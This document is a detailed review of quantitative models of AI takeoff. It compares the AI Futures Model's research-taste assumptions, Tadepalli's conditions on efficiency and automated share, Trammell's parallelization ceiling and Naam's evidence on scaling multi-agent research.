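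Lifland's December values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, software has to improve about 16-fold for taste to double, and each doubling of taste takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. The values were uncertain enough that 38 percent of the simulations still accelerated.

Small revisions can reverse the median result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives new taste estimates, published after P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste, shared early results. Lifland raised the value of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the recent pace. With everything else unchanged, this increases m to about 0.29, just short of the threshold. Halstead's estimates of 4.35 and 2.69 would increase it to about 0.36, and progress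 would accelerate.

### Which milestones need labor and which need ability

The AI Futures Project uses the model to forecast four main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. |
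| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. |

Automated Coder is mainly a milestone for coding labor. In the December version, AI reached it when it could use 5 percent of a company's compute to match the output of the company's whole human coding staff working without AI. A huge number of unimaginative copies that each need little compute would qualify if together they could do all the coding.

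The modellers originally dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still used this method. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff, or whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing the assumption about doublings alone could move the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

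In August the modellers switched to a method they trusted more, which extrapolates labor uplift in coding and does not include research taste. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers twice as productive (an uplift of 2), that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

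The METR version also has no separate taste parameter, and it has only 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In February 2026 it still produced a median date of 2032 for AI to automate 99 percent of AI research. So a forecaster can model most of the path to automated research using only labor and compute. Kwa did not use it to forecast progress after SAR, when superhuman taste could make progress much faster.

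After Automated Coder, additional coding labor matters less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. SAR requires AI research taste to match that of the top human researcher, and the later milestones require it to be much better. The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI research taste improves.

Assumptions about coding affect this later period mostly by changing when it starts. Kwa noticed that a less favourable time-horizon trend also lengthened the takeoff. One of the modellers then tried two ways of delaying Automated Coder until about the start of 2040, and in both cases superintelligence followed four years and two months later. A later start probably lengthens the takeoff because computing power would be growing more slowly by then.

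### How the model differs from AI 2027

The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) rested partly on a separate forecast of the takeoff. That forecast began with a "superhuman coder", which had to be as productive as an AI company whose coders were all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast, and 30 times as numerous. The definition of Automated Coder includes no such figures and requires less efficiency.

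The 2025 forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. They did not treat experiment compute as a separate input or allow for growth in computing power. In their forecast, once AI had automated all the research, each doubling of its speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as one in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027.

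The equivalent figure in the December model is 1.2, counting only improvements in taste. Only 17 percent of simulations were as explosive as the 2025 forecast. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how fast taste improves, which the modellers based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. Computing power keeps growing in the newer model, so AI can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, but the median run with Lifland's values took about five years to get there from Automated Coder. The August revision slowed the takeoff somewhat more by including the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software.

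AI progress soon outpaced the revised model's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report that AI progress at Anthropic was running at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect SAR in 2027. In the simulations that fit the new estimate, AI taste had typically matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. They have not established which of their assumptions was wrong.

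### Averages, parallel work and mixed teams

The model treats a lab's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, so the average rises slowly at first and faster as AI overtakes more of them. Kwa objected that the best researchers matter more than an average implies because they set the direction for everyone else. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, three with a taste of 3.7 and the others averaging 1.1. If the three left, the lab's average would fall by less than 1 percent, which is hard to believe as a measure of the loss if they had been choosing its main projects. If a few leaders make most of the important choices, AI could add little to a lab's taste until it was better than those leaders, and a great deal soon afterwards. The modellers had planned to try an alternative to the simple average but ran out of time. They thought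 a realistic treatment would be complicated because each human and AI researcher would need a separate budget of experiment compute.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that working in parallel reduces the efficiency of human and AI coders equally. It adds their labor together before applying the exponent of 0.5, so it makes no difference whether a lab uses its inference compute for more copies or faster ones. Kwa suggested that AI coders might coordinate better than people, and the modellers agreed that AI should ideally have its own exponent. The correction would be modest while compute is scarce. With an exponent of 0.7 and a ceiling of 10, the 11-fold increase in coding labor would raise throughput by about 60 percent instead of 40. Kokotajlo also wants to examine the opposite possibility, that some research steps must happen one after another and would slow a lab down even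 with plenty of compute.

The modellers also acknowledge that they leave out any complementarity between human and AI taste. If people and AI make different mistakes, a mixed team could choose better experiments than either would alone. The model would then underestimate progress while human and AI judgment are of similar quality. The omission matters less once AI is far better, because people would have few mistakes left to catch.

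A more basic objection is that coding and research taste may not be separate skills. Kwa suspects that they are two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones, and that early research taste is much the same as the planning a good programmer does. P-Zero's early results indicated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead similarly took this as a sign that human-level coding was closer too. If the two skills improve together, there may be little time between Automated Coder and SAR.

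Tests with checkable answers may also make taste look easier to acquire than it is. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, November 2026) divides taste into two parts, transfer and validity. Transfer is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will survive at full scale. A lab can check this by running the larger experiment, so AI gets plenty of feedback to learn from. Validity is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to measure. If both improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model gives TED-AI in June 2027. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates for validity are guesses. Most direct tests of AI research taste so far have used tasks with measurable outcomes, so they provide little evidence about validity.

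Research taste may also be of limited help outside AI research. The modellers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often dispute this conversion. They think the data AI would need in other fields may be slow to collect, however good it becomes at designing AI. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not address their objection, because AI research is the one field where they already expect fast progress.

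## The view that efficiency and the automated share must both improve

Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to models in which enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by giving research taste its own variable. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Extra copies help only with those tasks.

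In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires efficiency and the automated share to both improve quickly at the same time. Efficiency here means efficiency on the tasks that AI can already do. The automated share, which Tadepalli calls "capability", is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do at all. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

### Research as a set of tasks

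Tadepalli adapts a model that economists built to study automation across the whole economy, with inference compute in place of machines and other capital. A lab has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of inference compute. People and AI are interchangeable on tasks that AI can do, so their work adds up, while only people's work counts on the remaining tasks.

Multiplying the stock of inference compute by efficiency gives the total work that AI can supply, measured in human researchers. Tadepalli calls this effective compute. In the AI Futures Model, the same term means the computing power behind a model's training.

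Research tasks complement one another, so a lab that writes code a hundred times faster gains little if interpreting the results takes as long as before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage on another, but the lab can't leave any task undone.

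When the lab divides its staff and compute in the best possible way, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the automated share, X is effective compute and L is human labor. The formula holds while α is at most X/(L+X), and in that range all staff work on tasks that AI cannot do. Above that, the lab would have to spread its compute so thinly across the automated tasks that some staff would be more productive returning to them, and output is just L + X.

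Suppose L is 1, so that a lab without AI does one unit of work on every task and has an output of 1. With σ at 0.61, the formula gives these results:

| Automated share | Effective compute | Human work on each human-only task | AI work on each automated task | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 200 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 111 | 68 |

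With half the tasks automated, ten times the effective compute raises output by only about 27 percent. AI was already doing ten times as much on each of its tasks as people were on theirs, so the human half of the work limited the lab's output. Even unlimited compute would raise output only to 5.9.

Automating 90 percent of the tasks helps much more, because the staff can then concentrate on the last tenth. But output can never exceed L + X, which is 11 when effective compute is 10, so this step achieves nearly all the gain available from automation alone. Automating 99 percent of the tasks would still leave output at 11. With both improvements output reaches 68, and more compute could eventually raise it to about 366. The pace of progress rises less than output, because it depends on R^λ. If λ is 0.5, raising output from 4.3 to 68 makes progress four times as fast.

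With unlimited compute, the limit is L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is very sensitive to σ. The AI Futures Model's formula for coding labor has the same form with σ at one third, and Kwa's simpler version has σ at 0. Automating 80 percent of the tasks gives an 11-fold increase in the first and a 5-fold increase in the second, but allows up to a 62-fold increase at Tadepalli's value of σ, which comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy. Nobody has estimated σ for human and AI work within AI research.

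### Why one kind of progress is not enough

Tadepalli assumes that as software (A) improves, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), where η and μ are constant. Effective compute then grows as A^η, and the limit that human work places on output grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of the two.

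The growth rate of software is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the growth rate to keep rising, R^λ has to grow faster than A^β, and this gives two conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return, r_E, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. It is the returns to software research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. The automation return, r_C, is the number of times the human limit on output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. When both are above 1, each doubling of cumulative research speeds up research enough that the next doubling takes less time.

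If efficiency improves fast enough but the automated share grows too slowly, AI work becomes almost free on the tasks AI can do. The tasks left to people then take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

If the automated share grows fast enough while efficiency lags, people stop being the bottleneck, but the same amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it does with a fixed number of human researchers.

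Forethought assumed full automation from the start, so its model needed only a condition like the first. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every task, but the share left to humans can still shrink fast enough for an explosion. The speed of automation therefore matters, and researchers can try to measure it before automation is complete.

The model also treats every efficiency gain as extra copies. If a lab used the gains for serial speed instead, λ would drop out of the first condition. With λ at 0.5, this would double the efficiency return for the same rate of efficiency progress, which could matter a lot if the return is close to 1.

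### Measuring the two returns

The level of software has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But if software and research effort both grew at steady rates over some period, the efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The automation return is then the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort. Neither calculation requires knowing λ or β separately.

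Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at frontier labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives r_E = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The automated share is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons, specifically the length of task that AI completes half the time. METR (2026) found in its Time Horizon 1.1 results that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

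Tadepalli converts this into an automated share by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail for long tasks, so the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Human completion times for METR's tasks give k = 1.31, so that fraction is about 60 percent.

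Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which an explosion driven only by software would not have. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and counts only that part. The full calibration uses six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
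| Growth in time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The central values give r_C = 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the human limit on output about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95 percent interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C. Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. Only the automated share improved fast enough in 37 percent, only efficiency did in 7 percent, and neither did in the remaining 7 percent. The efficiency return, r_E, was lower than r_C in 80 percent of draws.

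Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of simulated draws that produced one, and Tadepalli chose the ranges for those draws to cover published evidence that is noisy and describes a period when people did most of the research. The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. The rest depends on how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

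### How fast is efficiency improving?

Half the weight in the efficiency estimate comes from one study of prices, *The Price of Progress* (2025). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated what it cost to run several benchmarks on the models available between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To limit the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host. This should keep prices close to the cost of running the models. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the figure was 3.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

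Tadepalli divides the other half of the weight equally among three estimates based on training. Two are similar to the price estimate, at about 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition. The third, only 1.1-fold, comes from a different study that Gundlach led, which retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. That study accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of training scale.

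The value of r_E depends heavily on which source is used. The price estimate alone puts it at about 1.4, and the third training estimate puts it at about 0.1. The low figure is hard to dismiss as an outlier, because an explosion with fixed hardware could not rely on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up with them. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that developers looked for improvements suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If their compute stopped growing, they might find other kinds.

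Newer price data suggest the opposite. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to a few hundredths of a cent in less than 18 months. These price declines include the effects of hardware and competition. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms accounted for roughly half to two thirds of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. If the same is true of the 13-fold figure, r_E would be between 1.4 and 2.

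The growth of research effort is almost as uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff growth at frontier labs, but many other organisations contributed to the open-weight models behind the main efficiency estimate. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, which would put r_E above 4. If research effort includes experiment compute, it grew about 3.2-fold a year and r_E falls to 0.8. The staff figures also begin in late 2022, while the price data begin in April 2024.

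The price of reaching an old score also doesn't reflect the cost of running the best available models. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost was rising by 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Tadepalli assumes that AI is equally efficient on every task it can do. But a task that AI has only just become able to do may need the newest and most expensive model, so a lab with fixed compute could run far fewer copies on it. The cost of that task would then fall quickly, but from a high starting point. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest at the highest scores, by 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond results, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

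### How fast is the automated share growing?

The automation return looks safer because its central value is far above 1. It stays above 1 when any one input is set to its least favourable value. It falls to about 1.35 if σ is 0, which means no task can make up for another, and to about 1.37 if k is 0.52. If both are true, it falls to about 0.5.

The low value of k deserves more attention than its place at the edge of the range suggests. Tadepalli fitted the central value to tasks longer than four hours, and METR's suite has only 15 of these with measured human times, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting to tasks longer than two hours gives k = 0.73, and lowering the cutoff to one hour gives 0.52. A true Pareto tail would give about the same value at every cutoff. Real research includes projects that take months, but the suite lacks measured times for most of its longest tasks, and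 some of the others had an eight-hour limit. Missing long tasks make the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k and exaggerates how much work each doubling of the horizon automates.

Errors in the time horizons themselves are a smaller worry. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Over three years of growth at nearly 7-fold a year, a correction of that size would change the growth rate by only about 4 percent.

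A more questionable assumption is that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much research. An experienced researcher might take an hour to decide which of two projects to pursue, but AI could remain worse at this than at programming tasks that take a person a week. If a lab needs such decisions, the human-only share could stop shrinking while time horizons continued to double.

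A more direct measurement also suggests slower automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 percent. At that rate, it would halve in about a year, whereas Tadepalli's central values for the horizon and k imply that the human-only share shrinks about 12-fold a year.

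Putting Anthropic's rate into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives an r_C of about 0.95. The automated share would then be at least as likely as efficiency to prevent an explosion. The comparison is rough because five months is a short period, and much of the change may have come near the end of it, so the latest rate could be higher. Staff may also keep doing tasks that AI could do. But the estimates differ on the level of the automated share as well as its rate of change. In the METR tasks that Tadepalli used, people spend 63 percent of their working hours on tasks of eight hours or less, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon would already count as having automated 63 percent of research.

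### Quality within a task

Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, which treats an AI that does the task brilliantly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a much lower cost. Tadepalli admits that the objection about first-year students still applies within each task, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

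Treating quantity as a substitute for quality is reasonable for work such as fixing a known bug, where an adequate solution is about as good as an elegant one. It is much less convincing for choosing a research direction. In the model, if AI can make that choice at all, many mediocre choices can substitute for an excellent one. An AI with far better research taste than any human would appear only as a more efficient AI. Tadepalli acknowledges that this rules out the kind of explosion the AI Futures Project considers most likely, in which AI's research taste rises far above that of the best humans.

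The data make this omission worse. Tadepalli's definition of the efficiency return includes better work on the same task, but the estimates measure only how efficiently AI can reach scores that earlier models had already reached, so they miss any gain from a model that does a task better than all earlier ones. Forethought doubled its own estimate of r to allow for gains in ability. A similar adjustment would raise r_E from 1.07 to about 2.1, well above the threshold. The size of the adjustment is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that better work has no extra value.

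Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the value of quality directly. They write AI labor as K · C^γ, where K is the inference compute available for research and C is AI ability, taken as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exponent γ determines how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth. Older estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference compute imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes a one-point gain on the index equivalent to running about 16 to 35 percent more copies. They warn that these estimates are out of date and combine studies of different tasks. The formula also assumes, without showing, that enough weak copies can always match a strong one.

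### Acceleration that does not last

Tadepalli's two conditions describe what happens as software improves without end. Progress can accelerate for a while even if one of them fails. The strength of the feedback loop at any moment is how fast research output grows as software improves, divided by how fast new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1.

In the worked example with an effective compute of 10, Tadepalli's central estimates put this ratio at about 2.4 when AI does half the tasks, but just below 1 when it does 90 percent. At the halfway point, each newly automated task frees people for the work that is holding the lab back. By 90 percent, freeing people helps little, and the lab depends on efficiency, which barely keeps up with the difficulty of ideas. So in many of the 37 percent of draws where efficiency improves too slowly, AI progress could still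 accelerate sharply partway through automation before slowing again. This temporary acceleration may matter more than the limit for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

The same point weakens a policy that Tadepalli draws from the model. Since an explosion requires both conditions, a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough. That would rule out endless acceleration, but it would barely change how much progress sped up while AI was taking over the human tasks.

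The same ratio was only about 0.6 in the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of ability raised research productivity by 9 percent, and they calculated that the threshold was 15 percent. Even 0.6 is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI made them four times as productive. The gap between 0.6 and 2.4 suggests that automation has so far helped research much less than Tadepalli's constant rates imply. Timing may partly explain the gap, since the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues covers a period that began in February 2025, and AI did almost none of Anthropic's research without close supervision until 2026.

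Constant rates are also unlikely to hold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some algorithms than others, with larger gains where a computer can easily check the result. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of a hundred would reduce the total by only about half, and further improvements would make almost no difference. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, its efficiency can at most double. Either problem would produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts of the system that AI cannot improve slow it down.

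## The view that added agents soon stop helping

In Tadepalli's model, extra copies of an AI achieve little while people still have to do much of the research. Once AI can do nearly all of it, a lab with enough copies could progress at any pace, as in Forethought's model. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a lab can only use so much research effort at once, even if AI does all the work.

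### A ceiling on research effort

Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine their results. A second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. In manufacturing, by contrast, repetition is useful, so a company that doubles its factories, staff and materials can make at least twice as many robots.

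The standard law of progress partly accounts for this through the parallelization exponent, λ. But even when λ is below 1, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell thinks there must be a limit to how much adding agents can help, and gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

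He therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is whatever allows researchers to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research effort is limited by the scarcer of raw effort and this technology, so he replaces R in the law of progress with the smaller of R and P, where P is the most effort that the lab can use at once. If P is 10,000 times today's effort and λ is 0.5, progress can be at most 100 times as fast as today, and effort beyond P adds nothing.

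P can rise. For example, the factory's engineers could test many changes at once if they had an accurate simulator of the production line. Trammell's example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power. He thinks such methods have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger problem. If so, historical data reflect returns below the ceiling and provide very little evidence about where the ceiling is.

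### Three cases

Suppose a lab has automated all its research and uses every software gain to run more copies. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion goes ahead as in the standard model. |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | The explosion still happens, but more slowly. |
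| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising. |

A simple model shows how fast the ceiling P must rise for software growth to keep accelerating. Let P grow in proportion to A^φ, where A is the level of software. Once the lab has more copies than it can use, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λφ−β). That rate keeps rising only if φ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. Each tenfold improvement in software therefore has to raise the ceiling more than fivefold if r is 1.4, or a little over twofold if r is 3.

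*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same threshold for a different problem, in which a lab moves a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Researchers the lab cannot use affect progress in the same way as those moved to other work. With r at about 1.4, the explosion turns into exponential growth if the unused share rises to 47 percent by the time software is ten times better and 85 percent by the time it is a thousand times better. A constant unused share only delays the explosion. With half the researchers always idle and λ at 0.5, it would take about 1.4 times as long.

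Estimates of r are therefore still useful, but less decisive than they seemed. If r is below 1, extra copies cannot cause an explosion in either model. If r is above 1, whether they cause one also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied.

This matters most for forecasts that give dates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and in which economic growth pays for more research. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. According to Trammell, economists and AI forecasters have so far left parallelization technology out of such models. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing,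 is incomplete.

Forethought's estimate of r converts gains in ability into extra copies. A limit on how many researchers can work together may not apply to those gains. If most of the "copies" in Forethought's simulation are improvements in ability, Trammell's ceiling would slow the explosion less than we would expect from the number of copies.

### Experiments that have to wait

One reason for a ceiling is that some steps in research have to follow others. Researchers have to use early results to decide what to try next, because no lab could run every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

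Each experiment also takes time, and even the fastest-thinking researchers would have to wait for the results. Many of the computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once without making each one much shorter. Making them much shorter requires better technology, such as faster chips.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, shows why this waiting matters for the most extreme forecasts. AI progress can become infinitely fast at a particular date only if the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, progress can still be faster than exponential.

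That could be very fast. Suppose each round of improvement takes a month, and software improves by a factor of 2 in the first month, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. Software never becomes infinitely good, but after ten months it is 2^55 times better, or about 4 × 10^16. This is beyond the top of the range that Forethought gave for the physical limits of software. So a minimum time for each round rules out a mathematical singularity, but not necessarily an extremely fast takeoff. However, the monthly gains in this example are invented, and a lab that could fit only a few rounds of experiments into each month might not achieve them.

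Forethought suggests that labs could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but this only partly answers the objection, because some steps will still have to happen in sequence.

### Coordinating a million researchers

The other reason for a ceiling is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers need to make different plans, learn from one another's results, choose which directions deserve more effort and combine what they find. Better ways to coordinate would let more of them work together usefully, but finding them is itself a research problem.

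Automated researchers have some large advantages over people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same context, so they don't need years of training or time to learn a project. They can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects the number of researchers who can work together to rise sharply when AI replaces human researchers. But this increase would happen only once, and a fast-growing population of copies could eventually reach the new limit.

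The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI agents have this problem badly. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to solve it by training copies differently and letting them learn from different experiences. Since neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, a team of AI researchers could become more diverse than a human team of the same size.

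Keeping a team together may also be an advantage. Human researchers sometimes leave a lab to start competitors, which AI researchers presumably would not do. Some growth models imply that this would speed up progress a great deal.

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as reducing the time needed to train NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers often use for tests. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The period has to be fixed because a group that works longer also runs out of easy improvements, which would make the returns to extra agents look worse than they are. The paper behind Trammell's report also suggests checking whether past improvements work independently of one another. If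 they do, different teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### Speed on many problems, little gain on the hardest

Trammell does not estimate where the ceiling is. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the experiments so far give reason to doubt that huge numbers of agents would achieve much. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) distinguishes speed from what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. Extra agents can solve many problems faster, but they do less to make harder problems solvable, and the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly or stop.

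Small experiments fit this distinction. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents ran trials about eight times as fast as one. But in *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of two, four and nine agents reached similar results with the same experiment compute.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is more optimistic. Running more agents for longer allows more attempts, longer searches and more checking, and the paper cites studies in which this reliably solved harder problems without any change to the underlying model. This may be compatible with Naam's view. If each small step up in difficulty needs ten times as many agents, adding agents will always help, but a lab will soon run out of compute. The paper also judges most of the output from its own agent swarms to be solid research of ordinary importance, with no breakthroughs.

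There is at least one apparent counterexample. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith mentions that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A swarm can evidently take part in solving a very hard problem, but it is much less clear how far a hundred agents, or one agent given more time, would have got with the same model.

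### From a hundred agents to a billion

Naam compares the gains measured in multi-agent experiments with the gains that forecasters assume in models of an intelligence explosion. His two graphs cover up to 100 agents and up to a billion. To put the curves on the same scale, he counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. The measured curves are already well below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and they are lower by many orders of magnitude at a billion.

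Three simple curves show where a gap of that size can come from. Two follow the standard law with different values of λ, and on the third, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount.

| Number of agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | Equal gain from each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 14,600 | 500 | 9 |

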